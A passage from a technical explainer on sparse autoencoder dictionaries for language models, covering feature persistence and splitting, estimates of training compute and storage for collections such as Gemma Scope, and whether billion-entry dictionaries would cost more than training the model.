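| 32,768 | 15,881 (48%) | 12,750 (39%) | 54% |

The persistent group grew about 50-fold while the dictionaries grew 64-fold. The percentages drop at 32,768 entries, even though those latents had to persist in only two larger dictionaries, compared with five for latents from the 4,096-entry dictionaries. But a second dictionary of the same size matched only 54% of the latents, so most of the turnover at that size seems to come from different random starts rather than the change in size.

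The figure of about 70% at 4,096 depends on the number of active latents and on how similar two directions must be to count as a match. When the researchers retrained those dictionaries with 128 active latents instead of 32, the share fell to 59% for Gemini and 64% for Nemotron. The minimum similarity for a match, 0.7, corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. Two random directions in thousands of dimensions would almost never be that close, but a match can still be a blend in which the original feature makes up only half of the squared length.

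Other tests support the same conclusion. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions. For principal components, which are the directions of greatest variance, the share was at most 15% and typically about 1%. The two embedding models also had features in common. By comparing when latents activated, the researchers matched about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in the largest Gemini dictionary with ones in the largest Nemotron dictionary, or 27,000 with a looser threshold. Shared latents included ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and species of milkvetch. Two separate models seem unlikely to share such specific features if dictionaries divide up the space arbitrarily.

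The theory may also explain feature splitting, which the researchers tested using the first letters of words. In the 512-entry Gemini dictionary, one latent responded to nearly all words beginning with A. The 2,048-entry dictionary had separate latents for words beginning with "ab", "ap" and "as", and the general latent responded to only 24% to 39% of the words in these groups. With 131,072 entries, the specific latents remained, but a general latent again responded to at least 93% of each group. The drop at medium sizes disappeared when the researchers gave the smaller dictionaries as many active latents as the largest, which suggests that having too few active latents had caused much of the splitting.

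On this account, each of Claude's eleven San Francisco latents blends a shared San Francisco direction with something more specific, because the sparsity penalty allowed too few latents to be active. A larger dictionary with a weaker penalty should have a general San Francisco latent again, with separate latents for whatever distinguishes the places. Nobody seems to have tested this on Claude, but the letter latents did change in this way. Their typical similarity to one another fell from 0.14 in the 32,768-entry dictionary to 0.01 in the largest.

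These results may not apply to frontier models. An embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, while the dictionaries for Claude and GPT-4 describe a layer in the middle of a network at every token. Peng and colleagues suggest the residual stream as a natural next place to test the theory. Their largest dictionary also had only 1/256 as many entries as the largest one for Claude. The share of latents that survive retraining was already falling at 32,768 entries, and if it continues to fall, most latents in a dictionary of tens of millions would not survive.

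Bereska and colleagues give a smaller example in which the count does level off. They trained networks with 64 hidden neurons on three simple tasks, each of which was to determine whether four bits contained an odd or even number of ones. They then trained dictionaries of 32 to 1,024 entries and computed an "effective" number of features, e^H, where H is the entropy of the latents' shares of the total activation. It equals n if all n latents are equally active, and is lower if a few dominate. When the sparsity penalty was 0.1 or more, this number stopped rising as dictionaries grew. At 0.01, it kept rising through the largest size tested, which the researchers attribute to features splitting. At 10, the penalty suppressed the features altogether.

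The plateau shows that features don't have to keep subdividing forever, at least in a tiny network. It doesn't show that a language model's features would run out, because the effective number gives rare features very little weight. A billion features whose frequencies follow Zipf's law, and which are equally strong when active, would have an effective number of only about 500,000. In one layer of Pythia 70M, 21,000 latents were active at least once, but the effective number was 5,600.

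The two lines of evidence also conflict on how sparsity affects splitting. In Bereska and colleagues' networks, features split when the sparsity penalty was too weak, which allows more latents to be active, while Peng and colleagues found that features split when too few latents could be active. Both could be right if there is a correct active count and features split both above and below it. Researchers would then have to find that count for each layer before they could trust any total.

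### Which counts have an answer?

Researchers can count the live latents in a dictionary exactly, but that count describes the dictionary rather than the model. They can also define exactly how many entries a given reconstruction error requires, as long as they fix the number of active latents, the training method and the text. By the GPT-4 scaling law, a normalised error of 0.25 would take about a billion entries with 32 active latents, but about 4 million with 128. OpenAI's "billions or trillions" is a dictionary size of this kind, but OpenAI didn't specify a target error or a number of active latents.

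If the atomic theory is right about language models, M has a definite value, which is the size of the smallest exact dictionary with a suitable active count and does not depend on the resolution researchers choose. The results on persistence and shared features make it plausible that a core of common features is definite in this sense. They provide much less evidence about rare features, which would make up most of M. For features that are curves, it may still make sense to count the curves, but the number of latents each curve needs depends on how much error researchers accept.

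The number of concepts that someone can read from a layer is the least definite count, because a probe can also read combinations of features, and there is no natural limit to those combinations. Amodei's "billion or more concepts" is closest to this kind of count. Researchers can measure it only if they fix a list of concepts, such as London's boroughs, and a rule for when a probe has read one successfully.

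Comparisons of feature counts between models are more reliable than estimates of the total in any one model. Bereska and colleagues note that changing the size of the dictionary shifts all their counts, but that differences between networks remain meaningful when the same set-up is used for each. Researchers could therefore establish that one model has more features than another long before they agree on how many either has.

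## How is the cost of a dictionary calculated, and what have large ones cost?

Researchers choose a dictionary's size, n, so they can calculate the cost of training it without knowing M. They also need the layer's width d, the number of tokens T used to train the dictionary, and the number of active parameters P in the subject model, which has to run on the text to produce the activation vectors.

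### Counting the operations

A sparse autoencoder has an encoder matrix and a decoder matrix, each with n × d entries, so it has about 2 × n × d parameters. In ordinary training, each token requires six operations with matrices of this size. Each operation takes one multiplication and one addition per entry, or 2 × n × d FLOPs.

| Operation | What it calculates | Can inactive latents be skipped? |
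|---|---|---|
| Encoder, forward | a score for every latent | no |
| Decoder, forward | the reconstruction | yes |
| Decoder gradient | how to change the decoder | yes |
| Latent gradient | how each activation affects the error | yes |
| Encoder gradient | how to change the encoder | yes |
| Offset gradient | how to change the offset b | no, but one calculation serves a whole batch |

The total is 12nd FLOPs per token, or 12ndT for the whole run. This matches the usual rule that training a network takes six FLOPs per parameter per token.

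Most of this computation is unnecessary because it involves latents set to zero. The autoencoder has to score all n latents to find the k largest, but the rest then contribute nothing to the reconstruction or the gradients. Gao and colleagues wrote GPU code that skips them. In theory, this reduces training computation by up to a factor of six, to close to 2ndT. In practice, they found that scoring the latents was much of the remaining computation, and that their loss term for reviving dead latents added about 10%. At the largest sizes, a naive implementation could be ten times slower than theirs.

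The other cost is running the subject model. As *PULSE* (2026), a study that uses existing dictionaries, notes, this takes roughly 2P FLOPs per token, or about 16 billion for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The subject model isn't learning anything, so it needs no gradients, and it can stop at the layer under study. If it runs to the end, the full cost is

12ndT + 2PT without skipping, or 2ndT + 2PT with ideal skipping.

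Training the subject model on D tokens took about 6PD FLOPs. With skipping, the dictionary therefore takes (1 + nd/P)/3 × T/D times as much compute as the model did. Without skipping, nd/P becomes 6nd/P.

For most published dictionaries, this fraction is tiny. Suppose researchers train a dictionary of 131,072 entries on 8 billion tokens from Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Even without skipping, this takes about 0.025% of the compute used to train Llama. Most of that compute goes to running Llama. Training the dictionary itself takes more compute than running Llama only above about 330,000 entries, or 2 million with skipping.

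### Memory and storage

Training with the common Adam optimizer stores four numbers for each parameter: the parameter itself, its gradient, and two running averages. At 4 bytes per number, that is 16 bytes per parameter. A dictionary of n entries on a layer of width d has 2 × n × d parameters, so these numbers take 32 × n × d bytes. For 131,072 entries and a width of 3,584, this is 15 gigabytes, which fits on one GPU.

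Activation vectors take up far more space than the text that produced them. A token of text needs about 2 bytes, while its vector in Llama 3.1 8B needs 8,192 (4,096 numbers of 2 bytes each). In *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (2026), Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov calculate that vectors for 1.28 billion tokens from one layer of this model fill 9.54 tebibytes (about 10.5 terabytes).

Researchers can generate the vectors during training instead of storing them, but then they have to run the subject model again for each new dictionary. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) calculated that, for the dictionaries Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models, keeping the vectors on disk for 10 to 100 days typically cost at most a tenth as much as regenerating them once. To train a single dictionary on the 9-billion-parameter model at full speed, the disks had to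 supply more than a gibibyte per second.

Storing fewer vectors and training on them repeatedly takes less storage and compute. Koriagin and colleagues tested this with 96 dictionaries on one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, fixing the total amount of training and varying how much of it used new vectors. With 1.28 billion training examples, a dictionary of 16,384 entries did almost as well on 20 million distinct vectors as on all-new ones, a 64-fold saving in storage. A dictionary of 131,072 entries needed 160 million, an 8-fold saving. Both work out to about 1,200 distinct vectors per entry. If U is the number of distinct vectors, the compute needed to run the subject model falls from 2PT to 2PU, but the compute needed to train the dictionary stays the same.

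They judged the dictionaries mainly by average reconstruction, which hardly depends on rare features. A feature that is active on one token in a billion has an 85% chance of being absent from 160 million randomly chosen vectors, and repeating those vectors can't add it. A dictionary of 131,072 entries probably wouldn't learn such a feature anyway, but a dictionary meant to find rare features couldn't save as much by repeating vectors.

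### What the GPT-4 dictionary cost

Gao and colleagues trained their largest dictionary, with 16.8 million entries, on 40 billion tokens. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width, so the following calculation assumes 16,384.

1. The product nd is 16.8 million × 16,384, or 275 billion. The dictionary therefore has about 550 billion parameters.
2. Without skipping, training takes 12 × 275 billion × 40 billion, or 1.3 × 10²³ FLOPs.
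3. With ideal skipping, it takes 2 × 275 billion × 40 billion, or 2.2 × 10²² FLOPs.

The compute required is proportional to the assumed width, so both totals would be a quarter lower at GPT-3's width of 12,288. Running the first five sixths of GPT-4's layers adds about 7 × 10²¹ FLOPs for every 100 billion active parameters. OpenAI has not published GPT-4's width or its number of active parameters.

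Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at around 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, which would mean that training the dictionary used between 0.1% and 0.7% as much compute. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, performs about 10¹⁵ FLOPs per second at its peak. At 40% of that speed, training the dictionary would take 15,000 GPU-hours with skipping and 92,000 without. At $2 per GPU-hour, one successful run would cost roughly $30,000 to $180,000, not counting the experiments needed to prepare it.

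Memory was a harder problem. By the formula above, the parameters, gradients and optimizer averages take 8.8 terabytes, and a running average of the parameters brings the total to 11 terabytes. Most of the experiments used batches of 131,072 tokens, and scoring every latent on such a batch at once would take another 8.8 terabytes at 4 bytes per score. Gao and colleagues split the dictionary into 512 parts, which reduces the 11 terabytes to about 21 gigabytes per part. The parts then had to exchange their highest scores on every batch to find the k largest overall.

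Even so, Gao and colleagues write that they lacked the computation to train the dictionary until it stopped improving. Latents that did well on their 61 classification tasks began to appear only after about 10 billion tokens, a quarter of the run. In their smaller GPT-4 dictionaries, the number of tokens needed for convergence grew roughly as the number of entries to the power 0.65. Doubling the number of entries would therefore take about 57% more tokens and about three times the computation. Gao and colleagues point out that this trend can't continue indefinitely, because each latent would eventually have almost no examples to learn from.

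### What Gemma Scope bought

Google DeepMind used its budget to train dictionaries for many layers instead of one large dictionary. Gemma Scope, released in July 2024, has more than 400 dictionaries with over 30 million entries in total. It covers three positions in every layer of the Gemma 2 models with about 2 and 9 billion parameters, and a few layers of a larger one. Most of the dictionaries have between 16,384 and 131,072 entries, and six have about a million. The team also released several versions for each position and size, with different numbers of active entries. Counting all versions, there are over 2,000 dictionaries.

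The two published figures for Gemma Scope's cost agree. Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope* (2024), puts it at about 15% of the computation used to train Gemma 2 9B, excluding the larger model that helped to teach Gemma 2 9B. Gemma 2 9B was trained on 8 trillion tokens, which took about 4.4 × 10²³ FLOPs by the 6PD estimate, so 15% is about 6.6 × 10²² FLOPs. Lieberum and colleagues put the figure at over 20% of the computation used to train GPT-3, or at least 6.3 × 10²² FLOPs.

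The formula 12ndT gives nearly the same result, about 6 × 10²² FLOPs, for the sizes and token counts that Lieberum and colleagues list, assuming five versions of each dictionary. Running each Gemma model once over the text adds less than 2%, because a single run produces the vectors for every layer.

That figure is low because the team stored 20 pebibytes of vectors (a pebibyte is 1,024 tebibytes). If the team had instead run the models separately for each dictionary, producing the vectors for the 9-billion-parameter model alone would have taken about 7 × 10²² FLOPs, even if each run stopped at the layer that dictionary covered. This would have more than doubled the project's total compute.

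### Later collections

Most later teams have published the sizes of their dictionaries but not the total computation. The table includes some of the missing totals, calculated using the formula without skipping. It counts each position and size once for Gemma Scope, but every version for the two Qwen collections.

| Collection | Coverage | Entries | FLOPs to train the dictionaries |
|---|---|---|---|
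| GPT-4 dictionary (2024) | one layer | 16.8 million | 1.3 × 10²³, or 2.2 × 10²² with skipping |
| Gemma Scope (2024) | every layer of two models, part of a third | over 30 million | about 6.5 × 10²² |
| Llama Scope (2024) | every layer of one model | 21 million | 1.0 × 10²¹ per billion tokens |
| Gemma Scope 2 (2025) | every layer of five models | over 1 trillion parameters | 6 × 10²¹ per billion tokens |
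| Qwen-Scope (2026) | every layer of seven models | 37 million | 1.5 × 10²¹ per billion tokens |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE (2026) | every layer of two models, part of a third | 16 million | about 2 × 10²¹ |

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) describes 256 dictionaries for Llama 3.1 8B, covering four positions in each of its 32 layers at two sizes. The team generated Llama's activation vectors during training instead of storing them, so a single A100 GPU was enough to train a dictionary. But Llama had to run again for each size of dictionary at the same position, and running it was a large part of the computation. Training one of the smaller dictionaries, with 32,768 entries, takes 1.6 billion FLOPs per token, a tenth of what it takes to run the whole of Llama 3.1 8B.

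Gemma Scope 2 covers the Gemma 3 models, which range from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (December 2025), the project stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as the first Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion parameters. The company did not publish how much computation it used. If the dictionaries were each trained on 8 billion tokens, like most of those in the first Gemma Scope, training them would take about 5 × 10²² FLOPs without skipping any computation.

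Both 2026 collections come from Alibaba. The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) includes dictionaries of up to 131,072 entries, but its description of the training gives no compute figure. For the Qwen3 dictionaries mentioned earlier, He and colleagues report using 14 H20 GPUs and between 5 and 9 billion tokens per model, but not the training time. The table's estimate for their collection is based on those token counts.

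Individual research projects are much cheaper. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports that training a dictionary on 1.5 billion tokens took about 12 hours on one H100. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) reports a total of 1,000 to 1,200 hours on the newer H200. That paper also studies a relative of the sparse autoencoder that imitates part of a layer's computation.

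Testing, which the cost formula leaves out, can take more compute than training. The benchmark study used about 84 GPU-hours to train dictionaries on language models and 500 to 650 to evaluate them, because it tested each one at many points during training. Shi and colleagues cite about 110 minutes on a consumer GPU for one round of tests on a dictionary with about 16,000 entries.

### One large dictionary or many small ones?

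By the formula, training 128 dictionaries of 131,072 entries takes as much compute as training one with 16.8 million, provided the width and number of tokens are the same. But small dictionaries need fewer tokens. If the exponent of 0.65 from GPT-4 applies, each of the 128 needs about 1.7 billion tokens to reach the same stage of training as the large one at 40 billion. Training the whole set would then take about 4% as much compute. Each small dictionary also fits on one or a few GPUs and can be trained separately.

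The set would need more storage if the dictionaries covered different layers. At 2 bytes per number, the GPT-4 dictionary's 40 billion vectors would fill about 1.3 petabytes. Gemma Scope's vectors took up about 17 times as much space because they were stored at 4 bytes per number and came from more than 200 positions in the models. This was despite the vectors being narrower and most of the dictionaries using 8 billion tokens or fewer.

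The cheaper set would also contain different features. Templeton and colleagues' rule of thumb implies that a dictionary of 16.8 million entries can represent concepts 128 times rarer than a dictionary of 131,072 entries can. Small dictionaries for different layers also repeat features, and Google DeepMind notes that many of the 30 million features in Gemma Scope probably overlap. A set of small dictionaries is useful for following a concept through the network, but it is little help in estimating how many rare features any one layer has.

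A dictionary that covers several layers could give a single entry to a feature that persists across them. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) includes some of these dictionaries and explains why they are expensive. In a cross-layer transcoder, which is one such design, each latent reads from one layer and helps predict part of the output of that layer and every later one, so it needs a separate decoder direction for each of those layers. A 26-layer model has 351 pairs of reading and predicted layers, so the decoder has 13.5 times as many parameters as 26 single-layer decoders with the same total number of latents.

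The number of parameters in a cross-layer transcoder generally grows with the square of the number of layers, and so does the computation in a simple implementation. McDougall and colleagues wrote code that skips inactive latents, which made the computation grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. The parameters still took up memory, so the team split them across many devices and trained cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest Gemma 3 models. To shorten training, the team started the multi-layer dictionaries from finished single-layer ones. Simply combining those produced many latents for roughly the same concept at different depths, so the team went through the layers in order and skipped latents that closely matched one already chosen.

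## Would a dictionary of billions cost more than training the model?

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues thought it quite likely that getting all of Claude 3 Sonnet's features, in all layers, would take "much more compute than the total compute needed to train the underlying models". They wrote that this "won't be tenable" and that the field must find much more efficient algorithms. They gave no number of features and no calculation.

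Training a dictionary takes 12ndT FLOPs, or 2ndT if the code skips every inactive latent. Researchers choose n, the number of latents, while the subject model determines d, the width of its activations. T, the number of training tokens, is uncertain because a larger dictionary needs more text.

### How much more text?

T grows as n^0.65 for GPT-4, and Gao and colleagues found a similar exponent, 0.6, for GPT-2 small. They warn that the individual fits are noisy, especially for GPT-4, because they tried only widely spaced learning rates. Templeton and colleagues studied how best to divide a fixed amount of computation between more latents and more training steps. As the budget grew, the best number of latents rose somewhat faster than the best number of steps, though they thought the trend might change at larger budgets. Both results suggest that T grows more slowly than n.

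Gao and colleagues note that the trend "must break at some point", since the text per latent would shrink towards zero. The frequency rule from the Claude experiment can help estimate when this becomes a problem. If a dictionary with n live latents includes concepts that appear about once in n tokens, the rarest will appear about T/n times in T training tokens.

| Dictionary size (n) | Tokens if T grows as n^0.65 | Appearances of the rarest concept |
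|---|---|---|
| 16.8 million (the GPT-4 dictionary) | 40 billion | 2,400 |
| 1 billion | 570 billion | 570 |
| 1 trillion | 51 trillion | 51 |

No one seems to have measured how many examples a dictionary needs to learn a rare feature, but a simple calculation gives a rough idea. Suppose someone already knew which tokens contained the feature and estimated its direction by averaging their activation vectors. If 100 other features of the same strength are active in each example, in unrelated directions, they partly cancel in the average. After N examples, the average has a similarity of 1/√(1 + 100/N) to the true direction, where 1 means identical. That is 0.98 for 2,400 examples, 0.92 for 570 and 0.58 for 51. A dictionary can do better by first subtracting the common features it has already learned, but it can also do worse because it has to discover which tokens contain the feature.

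The exponent of 0.65 therefore looks plausible up to a billion entries and doubtful at a trillion. A more cautious assumption is that every feature must appear a fixed number of times, so T grows in proportion to n and the cost grows as n². Koriagin and colleagues' figure of about 1,200 distinct vectors per entry fits this assumption because it was the same at two dictionary sizes, although it is based mainly on average reconstruction.

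### A billion entries on one layer

The GPT-4 run provides a starting point for a larger one.

1. At a width of 16,384, which is the same guess as before for GPT-4, a billion entries give nd = 16.4 trillion. The dictionary has twice as many parameters, about 33 trillion.
2. A billion entries is about 60 times the size of the GPT-4 dictionary. If T grows as n^0.65, it rises 14-fold, from 40 billion tokens to 0.57 trillion. If T grows in proportion to n, it rises 60-fold, to 2.4 trillion.
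3. Multiplying nd by T, and by 2 or 12, gives the cost.

| Growth of T | Tokens | FLOPs with ideal skipping | FLOPs without skipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| As n^0.65 | 0.57 trillion | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 1.1 × 10²⁶ |
| In proportion to n | 2.4 trillion | 7.8 × 10²⁵ | 4.7 × 10²⁶ |

The table leaves out the small amount of compute needed to run the subject model. A standard model with 100 layers of this width has about 320 billion parameters, and running it on the same text adds 2% to the figures with skipping and less to the others. At the same GPU price and speed as in the earlier estimate for GPT-4, the run would cost between $26 million and $650 million.

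The true cost could easily be higher. Gao and colleagues stopped at 40 billion tokens because they lacked the compute to continue, so a dictionary scaled up from that number would also be undertrained. The table also assumes that nearly all the latents stay alive. If 65% died, as in the largest Claude dictionary, a billion live latents would require 2.9 billion entries, which would cost six to eight times as much.

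Keeping rare latents alive might also require a change in method. Gao and colleagues use a loss term to revive latents that have been inactive for about 10 million tokens. They note that this sets a rough minimum frequency of one activation per 10 million tokens, although the term's low weight may allow rarer latents. If the nth most common feature is active on about one token in n, only about 10 million features are above that minimum, and the other 99% of a billion-entry dictionary would be below it. Researchers would have to wait for billions of tokens before declaring a latent dead, and truly dead latents would go unused in the meantime.

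### What do the models themselves cost?

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs is a reasonable yardstick for current models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than that. The forum thread *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) quotes the same article as saying that many of the models used considerably less, and reports that Anthropic clarified that the total includes reinforcement learning after pretraining.

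In a reply in that thread, Vladimir Nesov argues that the largest Claude models, Mythos and Fable, may well be exceptions that used more. He uses 3 × 10²⁶ for Claude Fable 5.0 and guesses about 1.5 × 10²⁷ for the larger model whose pretraining Anthropic has put off until January 2027. The research group Epoch AI had earlier estimated 1.5 × 10²⁶ for Claude Opus 4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Claude Sonnet 4, and marked both as speculative. It puts the largest known run, for xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10²⁶.

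The next table divides the cost of the dictionaries by the cost of several training runs. It assumes a width of 16,384 and 100 layers throughout, although the real models differ.

| Training run | FLOPs | One layer, a billion entries | 100 layers, a billion entries each |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, outside estimate | 2 × 10²⁵ | 0.9 to 23 times | 93 to 2,300 times |
| Upper limit for most 2026 Claude models | 10²⁶ | 0.2 to 5 times | 19 to 470 times |
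| Grok 4 | 5 × 10²⁶ | 0.04 to 0.9 times | 4 to 94 times |
| Anthropic's next larger model, Nesov's guess | 1.5 × 10²⁷ | 0.01 to 0.3 times | 1.2 to 31 times |

A dictionary for a single layer could take more or less compute than training the model. Dictionaries for all 100 layers take more in every row, even when the model is the largest and the dictionaries need as little compute as the formula allows. So if a frontier model has a billion features in each layer, and researchers train a separate dictionary for each layer with current methods, Templeton and colleagues were right that a complete dictionary would take more compute than training the model.

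According to Epoch AI, the computation used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a dictionary of fixed size would within a few years take little computation compared with training the model. But Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and larger models usually have wider layers, so each entry takes more computation.

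### A trillion entries

The upper end of OpenAI's "billions or trillions" is a thousand times higher than the lower end. A thousandfold increase in n multiplies the cost by about 90,000 if T grows as n^0.65, and by a million if T grows in proportion to n.

| Dictionaries | Lowest cost | Highest cost | Compared with a 10²⁶ run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One layer, a trillion entries | 1.7 × 10³⁰ | 4.7 × 10³² | 17,000 to 4.7 million times |
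| 100 layers, a trillion entries each | 1.7 × 10³² | 4.7 × 10³⁴ | 1.7 million to 470 million times |

Even the lowest figure for one layer is more than 3,000 times the computation Epoch AI attributes to training Grok 4. If training runs grew fivefold a year, they would take about five years to reach that size.

A dictionary of this size would also need far more text about its rarest concepts than the subject model had when it learned them. Showing the rarest concept 2,400 times, as in the GPT-4 run, would take 2.4 quadrillion tokens, 120 times the 20-trillion-token training set used in the earlier examples. That set would contain the concept only about 20 times. Researchers could repeat the text or generate more, but neither gives the same variety as new examples. At a billion entries the problem doesn't arise, because the rarest concept would appear about 20,000 times in the training set.

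### The size at which the costs are equal

We can also work backwards to find how large a dictionary could be before it cost as much as the model. The calculation below assumes no skipping and T proportional to n.

1. The GPT-4 run used 40 billion tokens for 16.8 million entries, or about 2,384 tokens per entry, so T = 2,384n.
2. The cost is 12 × n × 16,384 × 2,384n, or about 4.7 × 10⁸ × n².
3. Setting this equal to 10²⁶ gives n² = 2.1 × 10¹⁷, so n is about 460 million.
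4. For 100 layers, each dictionary can use only a hundredth of the computation. Since the cost grows as n², each can have a tenth as many entries, or 46 million.

| Assumptions | Break-even size, one layer | Break-even size, each of 100 layers |
|---|---|---|
| No skipping, T in proportion to n | 460 million | 46 million |
| No skipping, T as n^0.65 | 930 million | 57 million |
| Ideal skipping, T in proportion to n | 1.1 billion | 110 million |
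| Ideal skipping, T as n^0.65 | 2.8 billion | 170 million |

The break-even sizes for 100 layers are close to those of dictionaries researchers have already trained. The largest Claude dictionary has 34 million entries, and training one that size on every layer would take between 7% and 53% of the compute of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run at this width. For a training run of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOPs, the estimate for GPT-4, the break-even size falls to between 21 and 64 million entries per layer.

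This helps explain how Templeton and colleagues could be confident without knowing M. They had found about 12 million live latents in one layer and believed they were orders of magnitude short. A hundred times 12 million is 1.2 billion, far above the break-even size for a full set of layers under any of the assumptions in the table. Their belief that so many features were missing is uncertain, but the total could be well below 1.2 billion and still exceed the break-even size.

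### Memory, storage and time

Training a dictionary with 33 trillion parameters would also take about 524 terabytes of memory with the Adam optimizer, as much as 6,600 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each can hold. If those GPUs were H100s running at 40% of their peak speed, the run would take 12 weeks under the assumptions that require the least computation and nearly six years under those that require the most. Storing all the scores for one batch of 131,072 tokens at once would take another 524 terabytes.

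At 2 bytes per number, the activation vectors for one layer would take up 19 petabytes for 0.57 trillion tokens, or 78 petabytes for 2.4 trillion. Vectors for 100 layers would take up to 7.8 exabytes, about 70 times the roughly 110 petabytes stored for all of Gemma Scope 2.

Researchers could generate the vectors again for each dictionary instead of storing them. For a single layer, this takes little compute. But if they trained dictionaries for 100 layers one after another, running a model of 320 billion parameters on 2.4 trillion tokens for each one would take about 8 × 10²⁵ FLOPs in total, even if each run stopped at the layer under study. That is nearly as much compute as training the model. They could also run the model once and train all 100 dictionaries at the same time, but the dictionaries would need a total of 52 petabytes of memory.

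### An estimate from the expansion factor

Shortly after the Claude dictionaries appeared, Burget (2024), in *Quick Thoughts on Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried to reconstruct Anthropic's claim with much less arithmetic. He guessed that the model had 100 layers and imagined an autoencoder with an expansion factor of 32 at each one. He wrote that this would naively take 32 times the computation used to train the original model, or at least 32 times the memory. He acknowledged that a sparse autoencoder expands the residual stream, not the model's parameters, but still expected the estimate to be "directionally correct".

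The flaw is easy to repair. Let E be the expansion factor n/d. A dictionary has 2nd parameters, which is 2Ed², while a standard transformer layer has about 12d². The dictionary is therefore E/6 times as large as the layer. Without skipping, both take six FLOPs per parameter per token to train, so dictionaries for every layer cost

E/6 × T/D

times as much as the model. The number of layers cancels out, because a deeper model costs more to train in the same proportion.

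For E = 32, the first factor is 5.3. At a width of 16,384, this expansion gives about 524,000 entries. Based on the GPT-4 trend, a dictionary of that size would need about 4 billion training tokens, while a model with 320 billion parameters and a training run of 10²⁶ FLOPs is trained on about 52 trillion. The second factor is therefore about 0.00008. Training all 100 dictionaries would take about 0.04% as much compute as training the model, so Burget's figure of 32 times is too high by a factor of roughly 75,000.

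He also chose a very small dictionary, and this error has the opposite effect on his estimate. A billion entries at this width is an expansion factor of 61,000, not 32. With T = 2.4 trillion, the corrected formula gives 61,000/6 × 2.4/52, or about 470 times the cost of the model, the same as the highest estimate above. Burget's conclusion is correct for dictionaries of a billion entries, but an expansion factor alone can't establish it. Collections like Gemma Scope have dictionaries for every layer with expansion factors around 32 or lower, and they cost much less than the models they describe.

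Burget also mentioned the cost of analysing so many latents, even if software does most of the analysis. If a language model with 320 billion parameters reads 5,000 tokens of examples to describe each latent, a billion descriptions would take about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOPs, which is modest compared with the computation needed to train the dictionary. With a billion latents in each of 100 layers, the descriptions alone would take about three times as much computation as a 10²⁶-FLOP training run. A smaller model could write them with less computation, but would probably make more mistakes.

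In a comment on the post, Joseph Bloom agreed that training dictionaries for all layers at once could be worthwhile and called it an engineering challenge. He compared it to gene sequencing, where the Human Genome Project took on work that was too expensive for individual groups.

### Which assumptions matter most?

Training a dictionary with a billion entries for one layer would take between 0.2 and 5 times the compute of a 10²⁶-FLOP training run, depending on how much unnecessary arithmetic is skipped and how fast the amount of training data, T, grows. Ideal skipping reduces the compute by a factor of 6, and slower growth of T reduces it by a factor of about 4. Gao and colleagues' code already skips most of the unnecessary work, which makes the lower half of the range more realistic, although the savings are smaller in practice than in theory.

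With 100 layers, neither factor is enough to change the answer, and treating every layer separately matters more. Burget expected results to be very similar from one layer to the next, with subtle shifts in meaning, so researchers might settle for a sample of layers. Ten dictionaries of a billion entries each would still take 2 to 47 times as much compute as a 10²⁶ run. Using a single entry per concept for the whole model would avoid duplicates but, as with cross-layer transcoders, would not necessarily save computation.

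The estimate is much lower if a billion is the total for the whole model, as Amodei presumably meant, and each layer contributes its own share. Training a hundred dictionaries of 10 million entries, each on what one layer adds to the residual stream, would take between 1% and 6% of the compute of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run. A billion features could therefore require a few percent of the model's training compute or several hundred times as much, depending on whether the figure refers to the whole model or to a single layer.

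The target n affects the compute required more than any other assumption. With a trillion features per layer, a full set of dictionaries takes far more compute than training the model, whatever the other assumptions. With fewer than 46 million, it takes less than a 10²⁶ run under every combination of them. Most estimates of M from rare concepts and from capacity are far above 46 million, but they are subject to the same doubts about splitting and combinations as any count of features.

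Templeton and colleagues' statement also depends heavily on including all features, because the rarest ones account for nearly all of the computation. Under Zipf's law, the 100 million most common of a billion features make up about 89% of the activity on a typical token. A dictionary of only those features takes 1% to 2% as much computation as one with a billion entries. Training one for each of 100 layers would take 0.4 to 5 times the computation of a 10²⁶ run, compared with 19 to 470 times for the full billion.

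## Can the cost be cut, or the full dictionary avoided?

Researchers have found ways to reduce the arithmetic per token, the number of training tokens and the work repeated for each layer, but have tested most of these methods on dictionaries thousands of times smaller than a billion entries. Many researchers also now doubt that they need a complete dictionary.

### Routing each vector to one expert

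Even code that skips inactive latents has to score every latent first. *Efficient Dictionary Learning with Switch Sparse Autoencoders* (Mudide, Engels and colleagues, 2024) avoids most of this work by dividing the dictionary into N smaller ones, called experts. Mixture-of-experts language models use the same idea.

1. A small matrix with one row per expert, the router, turns the activation vector into a probability for each expert.
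2. The vector goes only to the most probable expert, which scores its own n/N latents and keeps the k highest.
3. Training multiplies the expert's output by its probability, so that the router receives a gradient and can improve.
4. An extra loss term penalises uneven traffic. Without it, a few experts could end up with most of the vectors.

The arithmetic falls from 12nd to about 12nd/N FLOPs per token, since the router is tiny.

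On a layer of GPT-2 small, routed dictionaries often reached the same reconstruction error as ordinary ones with about a tenth of the training compute, but they needed more latents. When both had 24,576 latents, they did slightly worse than an ordinary TopK dictionary, though even with 128 experts they roughly matched the older ReLU design. Mudide and colleagues also tried one layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and eight experts, and the share of variance explained fell only from 96.1% to 95.5%. The method did worse on the outputs of attention and MLP layers. For attention outputs in layer 8 of GPT-2, the share dropped from 85% to 80%.

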